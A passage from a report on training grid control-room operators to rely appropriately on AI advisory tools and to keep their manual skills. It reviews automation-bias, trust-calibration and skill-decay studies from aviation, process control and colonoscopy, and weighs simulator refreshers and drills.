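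Kroposki includes workforce training among the applications of AI in grid operations. But no known public study has compared System Operators who trained on AI-generated scenarios with others who trained on scenarios written by instructors. Until one does, the main measurable benefit of AI generation is the number of scenarios it produces, which is useful only if the scenarios are correct. An instructor should run each scenario, including the remedy on the answer sheet, through the grid model before a crew sees it.

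## Whether training teaches operators when to rely on an advisory

Trainers plant wrong advice in simulator exercises in the hope of teaching operators calibrated reliance, which means following the tool's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A course that makes operators less likely to follow wrong advice may also make them more likely to reject correct advice.

### Counting both errors

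Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The operator follows 89 of the right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones. Assume for simplicity that he always acts correctly when he overrides wrong advice and wrongly when he overrides right advice. He then makes 90 right decisions, 89 by following the tool and one by overriding it. The tool alone would have been right just as often, because the one error he caught was offset by the one good recommendation he rejected.

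The table compares him with three other invented operators.

| Operator | Right advice followed, of 90 | Wrong advice rejected, of 10 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The operator above | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| Suspicious | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Discerning | 88 | 7 | 95 |

The suspicious operator catches the most errors but makes the fewest right decisions, because good recommendations are nine times as common as bad ones. An operator who rejects a share *r* of the good recommendations and a share *c* of the bad ones makes 90(1 − *r*) + 10*c* right decisions out of 100. He does better than following the tool every time only if *c* is more than nine times *r*. If he rejects 5 percent of the good recommendations, he has to reject more than 45 percent of the bad ones. With a tool that is right 98 times out of 100, *c* must be more than 49 times *r*, so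 an operator who rejects even 3 percent of its good recommendations can't beat it, even by catching every error.

This arithmetic helps to explain a finding from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did best at creating content, while the gains in decision-making tasks were smaller.

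Counting right decisions treats both errors as equally serious, which they rarely are on the grid. An operator who rejects a good remedy may lose three minutes before finding another good one, while an operator who follows a bad remedy may push a line past its emergency rating. If following wrong advice counts ten times as much as rejecting right advice, the operator in the example has an error score of 91, compared with 100 for someone who follows everything, 32 for the discerning operator and 30 for the suspicious operator. The suspicious operator now does best despite making the fewest right decisions, so trainers have to decide how much worse one error is than the other before they can say how much suspicion to teach.

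A single score also doesn't show which kind of error an operator makes. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines a "trust calibration distance" as the reward a team could have earned with the best choices minus the reward it did earn. If each right decision earns one point, the operator in the example has a distance of 10, and so does someone who never questions the tool.

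*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, measures reliance on AI advice with two ratios. Participants make a decision before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. The first ratio is how often they switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. An operator who scores 90 percent on the first and 30 percent on the second gives up good judgments too easily. A trainer could measure this by having operators choose a remedy before the tool's list appears.

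### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists use two overlapping terms for excessive reliance on automation. Complacency is a failure to monitor or check an automated system well enough. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the automation doesn't report. This bias produces commission errors, such as when an operator follows a bad ranking of remedies, and omission errors, such as when an operator overlooks the worst danger because the tool left it off tomorrow's list.

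An early experiment on automation bias suggested that people can perform worse with an automated aid than without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students who used only the flight instruments had a much higher response rate than those with the aid.

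Rare failures are the hardest to catch, partly because checking for them seems like wasted effort. Suppose the tool is wrong once in 50 recommendations and checking each one with an EMS study takes three minutes. The operator spends 150 minutes on studies for every error he finds, and the other 49 studies only confirm the recommendation. If he has another call waiting, he has an understandable reason to skip the next study, and skipping it will probably do no harm.

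Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe a feedback loop. Good advice raises trust, and people who trust the aid check it less. If nothing goes wrong, the effort they saved encourages them to check even less the next time. Failures start a loop in the other direction, but an operator with a reliable tool seldom sees them.

A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The review found this bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second operator at the next desk is not a complete safeguard.

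### Being told about failures and experiencing them

The simplest training is a warning that the tool can be wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more by seeing it fail. In their experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and they had two side tasks to keep them busy.

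The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they practiced with the aid. The experimenters told all of them that it might fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but failed to report two of the ten for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

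When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned also overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in practice. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight students out of 10 and two out of 11), but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. At the second miss, 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others overlooked the fault. The warned students had learned about as much from one miss in the test as the others had from practice, but in a control room that first miss would happen on the live grid.

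Practice with missed alarms did not keep students from following the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters did, split almost equally between the two groups. Bahner and her colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead and had mirror-image results.

| Failures the trainees experienced in practice | Checking while the aid was silent | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
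|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | Increased | Did not change |
| Wrong diagnoses | Did not change | Increased |

The result for silent periods after practice with wrong diagnoses is the least certain of the four because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Still, the pattern suggests that grid operators who practice only with bad rankings of remedies may get better at rejecting them without becoming any more likely to look for a danger the tool has left out. A course therefore needs exercises in which the tool misses a danger as well as exercises with bad rankings.

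The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of experiencing failures, because the students whose aid missed faults also got prompt feedback. The experimenters had them record every fault to make sure they noticed the misses. After each 20-minute practice unit, an experimenter used these records to tell them how well they had detected the faults. A utility that planted errors in an exercise and never discussed them afterwards might therefore get a smaller benefit than the experiment found.

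### How long the effect lasted

In a larger experiment published in 2010, Reichenbach and her colleagues tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulator. The students practiced fault-finding by hand for about four hours and had to pass a test on another day before taking part. The experimenters then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

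| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure cut the error rate by about 16 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 29 points), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

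The students who had seen an early failure also checked more. In the groups that worked for two hours, they called up 97 percent of the data they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. The difference lasted the whole session, and checking did not take them significantly longer. Their trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but never reached the other group's level.

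The experiment covered only two hours, while an operator might take a course in March and not see a bad recommendation until October. The experiment also provides little evidence that a long run of good advice makes people careless. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure had no significant effect, and if anything the students made fewer errors after 20 than after five. Years of good advice may still have an effect that did not appear in two hours.

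These experiments suggest that the review's verdict on training is too strong if a trainer takes it to mean that training is not worthwhile. Early failures reduced the number of students who followed wrong advice, though some still did, and a utility can reasonably pay for that reduction.

But the experiments cover only half of calibrated reliance, because neither team's list of measures includes how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. The students may have become more discerning or just more suspicious, and the first table showed how different the results of those two changes can be. A utility that copies this training should count both how often operators accept a wrong diagnosis and how often they reject a correct one.

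### Feedback and knowledge of weak spots

On shift, an operator may never find out that he relied on the tool too much, because a bad recommendation can pass without consequences. A simulator can show him afterwards what each rejected remedy would have done. Software might also give this kind of feedback while the operator works. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that estimates how much a user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, then responds when the gap between the two grows too large. They logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law.

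The design by Ding and colleagues called for explanations when a user trusted the chatbot too much. In the logs, corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the trust the chatbot deserved in all six cases they observed. But a correction changes the chatbot's answer, so the gap can close because the chatbot deserves more trust, without the user becoming more careful. The result therefore does not show that operators need to hear what was wrong more than how the tool works. Ding and colleagues also did not set out to test cause and effect, and six cases would be too few to do so.

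Training could instead teach operators the particular conditions in which the tool is weak. Neither Berlin team tried this. Both warned only that the aid could fail, which gives an operator no way to tell which recommendations to doubt. An operator who knows that the tool ranks remedies badly while a certain transformer is out of service can concentrate his checks on the few days a year when that happens. In the earlier formula, he can raise *c* without raising *r* much.

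Air traffic controllers already judge when to rely on their tools, according to a field study. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers. The controllers' tools predict which aircraft may come too close to each other. One controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were never real, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another estimated that 90 percent of a tool's output was "spot on" and said he had learned where to be cautious by being caught out.

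Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours". On their account, controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and they keep adjusting that trust as they use it. Controllers also pass on tips to colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Procter and Rouncefield consider this informal learning as important as formal training, although they expect controllers to need training in the strengths and weaknesses of future AI agents.

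A utility could borrow a good deal from this study. Experienced operators may know about weaknesses in a tool that the vendor has not found, and an instructor could collect their examples before writing an exercise. But the study doesn't measure how well the controllers' trust matches the tools' reliability. The controllers also told the researchers that different watches use the tools differently, so one watch might not know about a weakness that another has found.

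Controllers also get quicker feedback than grid operators are likely to. They can see within minutes whether two aircraft were really going to come close, so they soon recognize a false warning. Grid operators may not notice a wrong ranking as quickly, and they have nothing to follow up when a danger is missing from the list. An update can also change a machine-learning tool's weaknesses overnight, making an experienced operator's tips out of date without the operator knowing it. Informal learning therefore works best for frequent, visible errors, and a utility needs formal training most for rare errors that go unnoticed.

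### What grid operators have done with AI advice

European transmission companies have done much of the public work on AI advice in control rooms. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) set out the French company RTE's idea of an assistant for its operators. It argued that operators face more information, more uncertainty and more separate applications than before, and that companies need to rethink the interface between people and machines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) still described AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "in its infancy".

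The best-documented tool in use is GridOptions, at the Dutch company TenneT. It suggests ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, mainly by switching substation equipment to reroute power. According to *GridOptions Tool* (2024), the tool's strategies significantly improve on those operators already knew. It uses mathematical optimization to search for good and varied options, so it isn't clearly a machine-learning tool, but operators face a similar choice about whether to accept its advice.

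In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. In the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded equipment and choosing a strategy. None failed a task, and four needed no help. The eight gave the tool an average trust score of 69 out of 100. Three also rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results on the tasks, so these ratings may make the tool look better than it is.

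The test does not show whether operators relied on GridOptions appropriately, because it included no situation in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest addressing it in further work. The trust score of 69 does not show this either, because the appropriate level of trust depends on how often the tool is wrong.

The last two steps in using the tool are to open a drawing of the substation and see exactly which switches to operate. The operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the switching actions. They may have been saving time sensibly, as experts do, but this could also be an early stage of complacency. Only a test with a wrong drawing or a changed substation could distinguish between these explanations.

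The American study *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* examines ACAT, a tool closer to this report's definition. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend actions when equipment failures threaten to push the grid outside its limits. The researchers chose an early-stage tool so that they could study operators' workflow before the design was fixed. Their pilot had one participant, so it tests the method but can't show how operators in general respond to the tool's errors.

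AI4REALNET, a European Union project covering power grids, railways and air traffic, is preparing larger tests and has written protocols for them with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators. The protocols include ways to assess operators' trust and workload, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's public summary for the year to September 2025. For training, the scenarios that matter will be those in which the AI is wrong and operators have not been warned.

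### Whether a better screen would do more

Some designers would rather improve the display than train the operator, and the Berlin experiments partly support them. Of the 11 students in the 2010 experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up all the data that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed to have looked at the data without taking it in. Teaching them to open more displays would not have helped, because they had already opened the right ones.

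A better display might have helped operators judge when to rely on the tool. In the overload exercise described earlier, the tool predicts a flow of 492 megawatts, while the operator's EMS study gives 552. Software could run that study automatically, show the two numbers side by side and mark any difference above 10 megawatts in red. Every operator would then have the comparison on every shift, including those who missed the course. But this works only for errors that the EMS can expose. If the tool leaves a danger off its list, the display has no pair of numbers to compare.

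Another option is to display how confident the tool is. Henrique and Santos cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which showing the AI's confidence in each case improved people's trust calibration but not their performance. An operator who learns that the tool is unsure of its first remedy still has to find a better one, and the display doesn't help with that.

Confidence figures can also mislead operators in unfamiliar conditions. During the transformer outage described earlier, the tool may report 95 percent confidence in a bad ranking. AI4REALNET's researchers are working on estimates of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant data. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, hosts AINETUS, a grid assistant that grew out of the project and includes explanations and uncertainty estimates. If such estimates reliably rise in unfamiliar conditions, they will warn operators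 when a general confidence figure does not.

Software could also decide when people should see the advice. Henrique and Santos report that Noti and Chen improved team performance in 2023 by showing advice in some cases and withholding it in others. Henrique and Santos's own program estimates which opinions to trust in each case, including the human's. On three sets of past decisions, it raised the reward by 10 to 38 percent. They calculated those gains from records rather than live decisions, so the figures assume that people would follow the program. People may not follow it, and those who do can become complacent about the program instead of the tool.

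Having the tool do less may not prevent complacency. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that took over different shares of the work and found complacency with all of them. A utility that switched from a tool that drafts instructions to one that only ranks remedies might benefit in other ways, but it couldn't count on its operators to check everything.

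The case for reducing workload is stronger, since complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. An operator with two alarms and a ringing telephone may know exactly when the tool is weak but not have three minutes to run a study. NERC's white paper gives similar advice about distractions. However, students who had experienced missed faults kept checking more than the others while both groups handled the same side tasks, which suggests that training can help even busy people. Viebahn and colleagues note that a higher workload might have changed their results, and none of these experiments compared a lighter workload with a training course.

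There is a strong case for changing the screen first when software can expose the error, as when the EMS can test a proposed remedy. Unlike training, an automatic comparison doesn't become less effective over several months or depend on operators remembering to be suspicious. Training matters more for omissions, for weaknesses that displays don't yet show, and for deciding what to do after a warning appears. Of the two, PER-005-2 governs only training, and a utility that buys its tool from a vendor may be unable to change the screen.

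### From students to System Operators

Most of the experimental evidence comes from engineering students in their twenties who had used the simulated system for only a few hours. A System Operator may have watched the same grid for 15 years. Operators are more likely to sense that a remedy will send power the wrong way, and they know that a mistake could cut power to a city. Both should make them harder to mislead than students.

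The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well, so the direction of the Berlin results probably carries over to operators. Those who have experienced a failure will probably check more than those who have only heard about one, and what they learn will probably be specific to that kind of failure. The effect sizes may not carry over, since even within the Berlin laboratory, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20 to 75 percent across experiments before the 2010 one.

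Errors would also be less frequent in a control room than in the 2008 test, where the aid failed on three of 14 faults within 100 minutes. Operators would soon stop using a tool that failed so often. If a tool is wrong once in 50 times, they have much longer between errors to slip back into old habits, and unnecessary suspicion does more harm because nearly all the advice they reject is good. Trainers may have to include many failures in practice sessions to give operators enough repetitions, but they should tell operators that the real rate is lower.

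The students' task also had a definite answer, since the data could show whether a diagnosis was right. Ranked remedies differ by degree. The first may work, the second may work faster, and the third may leave the grid weaker if another line trips. An operator who picks the second may be using good judgment, and an instructor who marks him down for rejecting right advice would teach him the wrong lesson. The clearest exercises for training and testing are those in which the top remedy plainly works or makes the overload worse.

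Researchers could measure how much of the effect remains among System Operators by having one group practice with planted errors, giving another only a warning, and presenting both with an unannounced error several months later. They would need about 64 operators in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the 2010 experiment, so several utilities would probably have to take part. The test should include enough sound recommendations to show whether the operators who practiced with errors have also started rejecting good advice.

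## Whether simulator practice keeps manual skill intact

Operators who take remedies from a ranked list get less practice at finding them on their own. Some trainers would make up for this with regular simulator sessions, where an instructor can choose harder cases than operators see in an ordinary week. Others argue that these sessions can't replace daily work because they are too few, too predictable or aimed at the wrong skills.

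### What an operator stops practicing

Relieving an overload by hand takes at least four skills, and an advisory tool doesn't affect them equally.

| Skill | Daily practice once operators follow a ranking tool | What a simulator can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out procedures | Mostly continues | Nearly all of it |
| Diagnosing the problem and working out a remedy | Falls sharply | Practice on problems the instructor can foresee |
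| Keeping a mental picture of the grid | Probably weakens, because the operator has less need of it | The habit of building a picture, but not today's picture |
| Coordinating with power plants and other companies | Continues as long as the operator gives the instructions | A good deal, if other people join the exercise |

The operator still notices the overload, calls the plants and watches the loading fall. He mainly loses practice at thinking of remedies and predicting what each would do. A simulator course that has him recite the overload procedure and read back instructions would therefore give him practice in skills he already uses every week.

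### Bainbridge's argument

In the classic paper on this concern, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation removes the practice a person needs to take over from it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person stands by.

People lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When the process then behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action.

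Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge thought operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and is likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

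Bainbridge's paper is an argument with some supporting studies, and not all of it applies to a grid control room. Precise timing in adjusting a valve by hand matters little to an operator who gives instructions by telephone. An advisory tool also leaves the decision to the operator, whereas she was mostly concerned with computers that act. But she also discussed advice, and thought that people who follow it react more slowly than people who work out their own actions, and get no practice in being "intelligent".

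She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who are still "riding on their skills". A utility that installs a ranking tool in 2026 may see no problem for ten years, because its operators learned to relieve overloads without one. Their successors will need to acquire the skill before they can maintain it.

Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and wrote that simulator practice must be provided if that idea is "laughable". She thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions, and one that shows changes over time to learn to spot gradual faults. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific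 responses.

### How much practice ten simulator runs replace

Suppose an operator relieves 48 overloads a year by hand. The company then installs a tool that searches for a remedy in 95 percent of cases, which leaves him 2.4 a year to solve himself. Ten simulator runs a year, all announced in advance, would bring the total to 12.4.

| | Remedies found by hand each year | Average gap | Of these, without warning |
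|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 48 | 8 days | 48 |
| With the tool | 2.4 | 5 months | 2.4 |
| With the tool and ten simulator runs | 12.4 | 1 month | 2.4 |

The simulator runs restore about a fifth of the lost practice, but they give operators no practice at recognizing, in the middle of other work, that a problem has arisen and that the tool can't help with it.

The one-month average gap also depends on spreading out the runs. If the company fits all ten into a two-day course in March, the operator has only real overloads to practice on for the rest of the year. If these come at random, averaging 2.4 a year, he has a 30 percent chance of going the six months after the course without working out a remedy by hand.

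Replacing all the lost practice would take 45.6 runs a year. At 20 minutes each, that is 15 hours 12 minutes per operator, or 608 hours for a company with 40 operators. A company might manage this for one important task but not for 20.

The count is a crude measure, though, and in some ways it understates the value of simulator practice. Many of the 48 real overloads may have been nearly identical, involving the same line and two power plants on similar hot afternoons. Ten varied exercises, each followed by an explanation of what the rejected remedies would have done, could teach more than 40 repetitions of a familiar case. Researchers have to measure performance to find out how much more.

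### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills decline when people stop using them. There was almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person had dropped to about the 8th percentile of scores at the end of training.

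Skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. This is a concern for overload relief, where the hard part is predicting where the power will flow.

Later work makes the size of the loss less certain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. It identifies several factors that may affect how quickly people lose skill, including the task's complexity and whether they get occasional chances to perform it. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that researchers still can't say definitively how much skill people retain after disuse.

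An average test score can hide lost skill because people relearn during the test. Suppose an operator who used to relieve an overload in 14 minutes takes 24 on his first attempt after a long gap, then 18, 15, 14 and 14 on the next four. His average of 17 minutes looks respectable, but on shift he gets only the first attempt, which would be too slow if the line's emergency rating allowed 20 minutes. A trainer who wants to know whether a skill has faded should record the first run separately and treat the rest as practice.

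These studies also concern people who stopped doing a task altogether. An operator with an advisory tool still deals with overloads every week and may keep some of the skill by following what the tool does. Airline pilots are in much the same position.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew for about five hours with various combinations of automation switched off, while the experimenters scored their flying and asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about.

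Most of the pilots' handling skills had lasted. Only two of the 16 said they practiced at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, turned off. Yet the pilots mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude without these aids. They did worst with partial automation, when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on. In that condition, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases after abandoning a landing, compared with two of 32 when they flew without the autopilot or flight director.

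The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of flying. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route from point to point, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained in this method but were out of practice. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average error in those five was 4,686 feet. When they steered by hand while the computer managed the route, their altitude errors on the arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet. A pilot who is nearly 5,000 feet from the right altitude has probably lost track of the next step rather than steered imprecisely.

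The experimenters also secretly disabled the instrument failure warnings and gave each pilot three failures to detect. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with detecting failures and other mental tasks than with handling the aircraft. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, while cognitive skills require stopping to think about the situation and past experience.

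This agrees with an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without instrument flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost a good deal of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of steps and recognize abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots, so the study measured how well the pilots performed in the simulator, not how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been very good at beacon navigation. Although US airlines regularly train their pilots in simulators and these weaknesses existed anyway, the results don't show that simulator training fails, because the sessions can hardly have maintained a skill that none of the pilots reported practicing. For a utility, this means that simulator time helps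 only the skills it exercises, and that operators need more of it for manual diagnosis than for procedures.

Mind-wandering may also have mattered. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and his colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation. Better skills could also reduce mind-wandering, since a pilot who understands navigation well may find it easier to stay interested in what the computer is doing.

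An older experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) points to the same problem. They had people navigate with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do, and how well they understood it depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

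An operator may know how to find a remedy and still be slow when the advisory tool crashes, because he hasn't been following which plants have room to raise their output. A simulator session months earlier can't prevent this. He needs to know the current state of the grid, which he can learn only by working with the real grid.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who were used to this help did worse without it.

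The study compared examinations at four Polish centers in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. Once the centers had the system, the appointment date determined whether it was on or off. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years in practice. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward, a fall of about 6 points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

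*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills and found only this study. It treats the result as an early signal because other things may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the decline, since the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase and attribute it mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program. They also note that the centers with the best initial detection rates declined the most, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

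The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found on their own before AI arrived. If doctors had only lost skill at working alone, examinations with AI should have done at least as well as before. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed in ways the adjustments missed, or the doctors had become less careful in general.

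Even if AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. In about three months after AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 examinations without it, not counting the first 100 at each center. That is 82 percent of the earlier number, a much smaller drop than the one from 48 to 2.4 in the overload example. The researchers suspect that regular support makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they have to work alone. If so, more simulator practice would not obviously help, since people already concentrate when an instructor is watching.

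A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
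|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear sign that they kept any of that gain once it was gone.

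For the experienced doctors, the trial can't exclude a modest loss, because the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. These doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

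Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once people stop using the tool. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the system was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with experience over that time.

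Even a temporary effect would be a problem for a utility, because an operator whose advisory tool crashes during an emergency was probably relying on it an hour earlier and has no time to readjust. His situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors, though neither study tested how people perform in the first minutes after losing a tool.

### Measuring the loss among grid operators

None of these studies tested grid operators, so a utility can't use their numbers to predict how fast its own operators will lose the ability to relieve an overload. Operators are less like doctors searching an image for something small than like the pilots, who also watch a complex system, follow procedures and rarely face a serious failure, though the resemblance is only partial.

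To measure a tool's effect on manual skill, a company needs to test its operators before the tool is in use. It could time all 40 operators on their first attempt at relieving an unfamiliar overload by hand in the simulator, then repeat the test a year later with a different overload of similar difficulty. Half the operators should take the two overloads in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't skew the comparison. If individual operators' times typically vary by about four minutes between tests for other reasons, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average slowdown of just under two minutes.

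The check sheets that companies keep for one-time verification wouldn't serve this purpose, because they needn't record how long an operator took or whether he had a tool. A slowdown could also have another cause, such as a reorganization of shifts. Comparing the results with those of a similar company without a tool would help rule that out.

### Refreshers, drills and shifts without the tool

A company can try to preserve manual skill through spaced simulator refreshers, unannounced drills, or some shifts without the tool. The figures below continue the example of 40 operators who each handle 48 overloads a year.

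| Remedy | Extra remedies found by hand, per operator per year | Staff time per year | Main risk to the live grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 20-minute simulator runs, spread over the year | 10 | 133 hours | Someone has to cover the desk |
| Two 20-minute unannounced drills | 2 | 27 hours | Someone may mistake the drill for a real event |
| One shift in ten without the tool | 4.6 | Depends on who watches the tool | A slower or worse response to a real overload |

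Spaced refreshers provide the most practice for the least risk and are the best way to counter forgetting. Ten monthly runs take no more simulator time than ten runs in one week, and they keep the gap between attempts to about five weeks, but they are harder to schedule. Spaced refreshers don't help an operator keep track of the current state of the grid or make him more attentive during routine shifts.

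Unannounced drills are too infrequent to maintain a skill by themselves, and are more useful for checking whether a skill has faded. The safest version is in a scheduled simulator session, where the instructor shuts off the advisory tool halfway through an exercise that seems to be about something else. Because the session is scheduled, the operator still expects something to happen that day. A drill at a spare desk in the control room gives less warning, but a second person has to run the real desk, and everyone on the telephone has to know that the instructions are not real.

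The company could instead switch off the tool on a live shift without warning. This would be hard to justify when a simulator can do nearly the same job. Bainbridge also thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

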